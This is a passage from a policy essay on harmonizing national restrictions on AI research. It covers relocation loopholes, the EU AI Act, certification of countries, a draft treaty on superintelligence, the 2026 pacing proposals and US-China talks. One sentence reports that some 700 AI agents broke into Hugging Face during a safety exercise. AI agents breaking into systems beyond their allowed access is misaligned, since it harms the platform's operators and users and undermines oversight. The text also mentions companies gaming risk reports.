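| Definition | A covers any method that makes training much cheaper. B covers only work intended to produce self-improving systems | Do the same experiments in B and call them cost-saving |
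| Licence trigger | A requires a licence for training above 10²² computing operations, B above 10²⁴ | Train a model 50 times over A's limit in B |
| Penalties | A imprisons offenders. B charges a small fine | Move to B and treat the fine as a business expense |
| Remote work | A covers anyone working from its territory. B covers only work on machines in its territory | Live in B and log in to machines in a third country |
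| Rented computing | A makes data centres check who their customers are. B doesn't | Rent machines in B through a shell company |
| Foreign subsidiaries | A holds a parent company responsible for its laboratories abroad. B doesn't | Move the parent company to B |
| Publication | A restricts detailed descriptions of banned methods. B lets anyone publish them | Send the draft to a co-author in B |

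Countries would probably find the definition of restricted research hardest to apply consistently. A method that makes it cheaper to train a model to read X-rays may do the same for a general-purpose model. If the law depends on the researcher's purpose, researchers can state a harmless one. If it depends on the likely result, officials have to predict that result, as they did during the 2014 pause on virus research, and two governments may disagree about the same proposal.

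A limit on computing operations is easier to copy from one law to another, but countries would also have to agree on how to count the operations. Suppose each country counts only the training done on its own territory. A company facing a limit of 10²⁴ operations could do 9 × 10²³ in country A, send the half-trained model to country B and do another 9 × 10²³ there. The model's total training would be well over the limit, but the company would have broken neither law.

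A company whose civilian research became illegal might also be able to continue it under a defence contract, without leaving the country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt military and national-security uses, and that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents. To keep companies from doing this, an agreement would have to bind governments as well as companies.

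Differences between national rules can also be useful, because countries learn from each other. Britain licensed mitochondrial replacement while the United States barred it, and doctors everywhere can now study the British results. If a common rule turned out to be mistaken, every country would have made the same mistake. A common minimum only partly solves this, since it stops any country from trying something more lenient.

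Members could keep some of the benefit by letting a few licensed laboratories do restricted work under inspection and share the results. They could also make the rule expire unless they renewed it. But people who favour the strictest AI rules think the first serious mistake could be irreversible, in which case nobody could learn from it.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based or trained the model. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual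 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, this power began in August 2026.

The Act mostly regulates products, though. It exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. An American company could run a worrying experiment in California, keep the resulting model for its own engineers, and have few if any duties under the Act.

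In September 2026, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rules on release are easier to harmonize than rules on research because regulators can see what is on sale, but they don't prevent accidents during testing. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls a safety exercise.

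The EU could make access to its market depend on everything a company does, including research on models it never sells. To enforce this, European inspectors would need access to laboratories in California or Shenzhen, and the American and Chinese governments might refuse.

### When losing customers would stop a company from moving

Here is an example with invented numbers. Restricted research would add 20 to a company's value, and moving abroad to do it would cost 10. Customers in the countries that have joined an agreement account for sales worth 70 to the company, and it would lose all of them if those countries excluded it. If *p* is the chance of exclusion, moving pays only if

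20 − 10 > 70 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be below one in seven, or about 14%.

The threat can therefore work even if exclusion is far from certain. But the members have to both discover the move and act on it. If they discover half of such moves and punish a quarter of those they discover, the chance of exclusion is one in eight, and the company moves. The result also depends on the other numbers:

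| Change to the example | When moving pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | Exclusion is less likely than 1 in 7 |
| Members account for 35 of sales instead of 70 | Exclusion is less likely than 2 in 7 |
| Moving costs 5 instead of 10 | Exclusion is less likely than 3 in 14 |
| Moving costs 20 or more | Never |
| The research is worth more than 80 | Always, even if exclusion is certain |

AI companies may well expect gains large enough to outweigh their current sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, boasts of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. A company that expected restricted research to win it a large part of such a market might accept losing its current customers. But much of the new market would also be in the member countries, so exclusion would reduce the gain as well.

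A bigger weakness is that members may not carry out the threat of exclusion. Their own hospitals and businesses would lose a product they relied on, and the company would lobby hard for an exception. The threat is more believable if exclusion follows automatically from a rule members adopted in advance.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that states set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's regulation of civilian AI meets common standards. The organization would certify countries, not individual companies or projects. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to adopt both trade restrictions to earn its certificate.

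One proposal for harmonizing AI rules borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. This also hurts legitimate companies in those countries, which gives them a reason to press their governments for better rules.

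In the example, certification would make exclusion much more likely, because members would only have to know where the company was based, not prove what it was doing in its laboratory. The chip restrictions would also raise the cost of moving, and if they added 10, moving would never be worthwhile.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start with only partial agreement on standards and let the trade restrictions draw in others. This makes sense if the founders are large markets. They exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect it to need a different approach, so developers could still avoid the standards by working under a defence contract.

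Customs officers would find the import ban as hard to apply as a ban on electronics made using CFCs, because a car may show no trace of the AI its designers used. Members would also hesitate to refuse a certificate to the United States or China, because cutting off trade with either would do enormous damage to their own economies.

A country can gain most by staying out when everyone else joins. If ten countries allow restricted research, they have to compete for it, but if nine of them join the agreement, the tenth can attract all of it. Growing membership also makes companies with large sales easier to deter. When members' share of the sales in the example rises from 35 to 70, the chance of exclusion needed to deter the company falls from two in seven to one in seven. The last permissive country would therefore attract mainly researchers with nothing to sell.

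### Groups with nothing to sell

Now suppose five researchers have found a more efficient way to train AI systems. The banned work is worth 2 to them, and moving costs 1. They have no customers to lose, so they gain by moving even if every member is certain to exclude them. Chip restrictions barely affect them either, since they can rent the few machines they need.

A project to train one of the largest models, by contrast, depends on a big data centre and on investors who expect revenue from customers around the world. Members have a good chance of noticing such a project and can threaten its sales and chip supply.

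Even so, a small group may depend on large companies. If its method is useful only to someone with a big data centre, it will probably need to sell the method to a developer that has customers in member countries. Members could ban that developer from using it. This restriction fails if the group publishes its method for free, or if the method works so well that nobody needs a big data centre.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

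The most detailed proposal to restrict AI research itself comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China and intended to include every country. The agreement would last until scientists could show that superintelligence was safe, which might take decades.

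The draft combines limits on computing with limits on research:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times that.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring, and inspectors check that it uses only approved methods.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
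- Members prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They still allow specialized AI such as self-driving cars.
- Members restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. They can use sanctions and visa bans against violators, and escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project.

The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden group within the chip limit could therefore do small experiments but not large training runs. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at nearly 50 times as many chips.

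But a limit on computing gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in under three weeks without permission. A single invention can also reduce the number suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it by an estimated factor of seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start, and if it succeeded, the agreement would fail.

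Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think these trends make it necessary. The restrictions could help without stopping all research. If the number of operations needed fell by a third each year instead of two thirds, it would take about 11 years, rather than about four, to drop from today's 10²⁴ to 10²². The extra seven years might be enough to make such systems safe or to replace the agreement with a better one.

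Verification would be hard, especially for small projects. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If there are 20,000, a hundred inspectors each interviewing one person every working day could see everyone about once a year. Interviews won't reliably catch a good liar, but a secret project needs several people to keep lying, and any of them might report it.

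That estimate dates from 2025, and AI systems have since taken over more of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says progress has sped up since roughly the summer of 2026 mainly because AI has become better at building its own successors. He has seen this at first hand, but he also has an interest in describing his products as powerful. If AI agents can do much of the work, a project may need only a few people, and they may not be on any inspector's list. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive.

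### Rules that follow people, money and knowledge

Governments have four main ways to reach researchers who have no sales to lose. These differ considerably in which researchers they would fail to reach and in the burdens they would place on everyone else.

Funding conditions do the least harm to individual freedom, because researchers can refuse the money. The American biology policy of 2026 requires universities to report even privately funded work, and a similar AI policy could cover universities, government contractors and companies that use publicly funded computers, but not a startup that relies on private investment. Governments could also forbid domestic investors to fund restricted research abroad, as the United States already does for some Chinese AI companies. Funding conditions would mainly burden the many grant holders who would have to prove they weren't doing anything forbidden.

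Employer rules would make a company responsible for restricted research anywhere in its corporate group, including work done by contractors or on rented machines. Such a rule would have removed the advantage of RSA's Brisbane subsidiary, which sold encryption the parent couldn't export. Companies keep records that inspectors can check, and their employees can report violations. But engineers who want to continue can resign and start their own group. Employers may also become too cautious. Some American space companies stopped hiring foreigners because of ITAR, and an AI company might stop its staff from working on anything close to a banned topic.

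Legal duties that apply to a country's nationals abroad would cover people who resign and emigrate. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at certain factories in China, even if they live there. But German scientists feared prosecution under a 2002 stem cell law for joining foreign projects that used newer cell lines, and in 2008 parliament limited the law's criminal penalties to work inside Germany.

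A duty based on nationality binds only citizens of the country that imposes it. Many of the leading AI researchers in the United States are foreigners. An American law on nationals would not cover a Chinese or Indian citizen who left, so the researcher's own government would have to adopt the same duty. Extradition also depends on matching rules, because countries normally hand people over only for acts that are crimes under their own law too.

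Laws that let a country prosecute its scientists for work they do abroad weaken the freedom to escape a bad law by leaving, which matters most to people from repressive countries. A government with this power might also use it against dissidents. Many people accept this kind of law for bribery or child abuse, which almost everyone considers wrong. It would be much harder to justify for an experiment that is legal and respected in the country where the scientist lives.

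The last option is to limit the sharing of technical knowledge. A single leak can spread a method, so this may be the only rule that helps after someone has made a dangerous discovery. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a paper on AI can spread around the world within minutes. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it gave up after another publication printed similar information.

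Limits on publication would also do the most damage to science. Other researchers couldn't check secret results, and people working on AI safety often need to know how the newest systems work. Limits on explaining methods to foreigners would disrupt almost every large AI laboratory and university department. In the United States, they would also raise the free-speech question that the courts never finally settled for encryption code.

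Governments could reasonably start with funding conditions and employer rules, which would cover most organized research. Duties on nationals would be easier to defend if they applied only to a short list of experiments that many countries had banned. Publication limits make more sense for detailed instructions than for whole subjects. A determined group with private money could still work in a permissive country, but if several countries adopted these rules, it would have fewer experienced people to hire and fewer potential investors, and its work would probably take longer.

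Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede the point but think the present course is riskier, because someone who controlled an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive only if you think superintelligence is a realistic near-term prospect, and researchers would lose some privacy whether or not that is true.

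### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

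In September, Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he asked other companies to do the same. He proposed that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps move on to a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

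In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought such a federal law should set a minimum that individual states could exceed. That would preserve some diversity in the rules.

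A speed limit would apply to research inside companies as well as to products, so it is more relevant to relocation than the EU AI Act. But Amodei designed the plan for companies at the frontier. It would do little to restrain a small group working on algorithms, apart from the stronger controls he wants on chips, stolen models and remote access to data centres.

Verification can be hard even when companies cooperate, as early experience with evaluators shows. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily game its risk reports if it wanted to. Verification between rival governments would be even harder because they would have more to hide from each other.

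Other critics object to who would write the rules. Karpf notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Toda Peace Institute argues that democracies weaken their standing when they write rules without involving others, and proposes a United Nations process on verification instead.

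Rules that apply only above a high computing threshold would mostly burden the leading companies, which reduces the risk of entrenching them. Limits on algorithm research carry more of that risk, because a large company can afford lawyers and licences, while a group of five may give up. So the objection that regulation favours incumbents is strongest for algorithm research, which is also the easiest kind to relocate.

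### The US–China dialogue

Any common rule would need both the United States and China, whose talks on AI have moved slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally viewed American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

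Talks resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, had urged them to also discuss slowing AI development at the September meeting, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

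On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet on 18 and 19 November, HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports. China supports the talks but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

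Even the warning channel needs some harmonization. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Common definitions and reporting duties would also help a later agreement on research. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support.

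In *America First*, mtslive argues that the United States may be able to slow down without waiting for China, because no other country can currently produce a frontier model. Scher and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the United States could gain at most half a year by pausing alone, but could gain the full two years by pausing with China, even if no other country joined.
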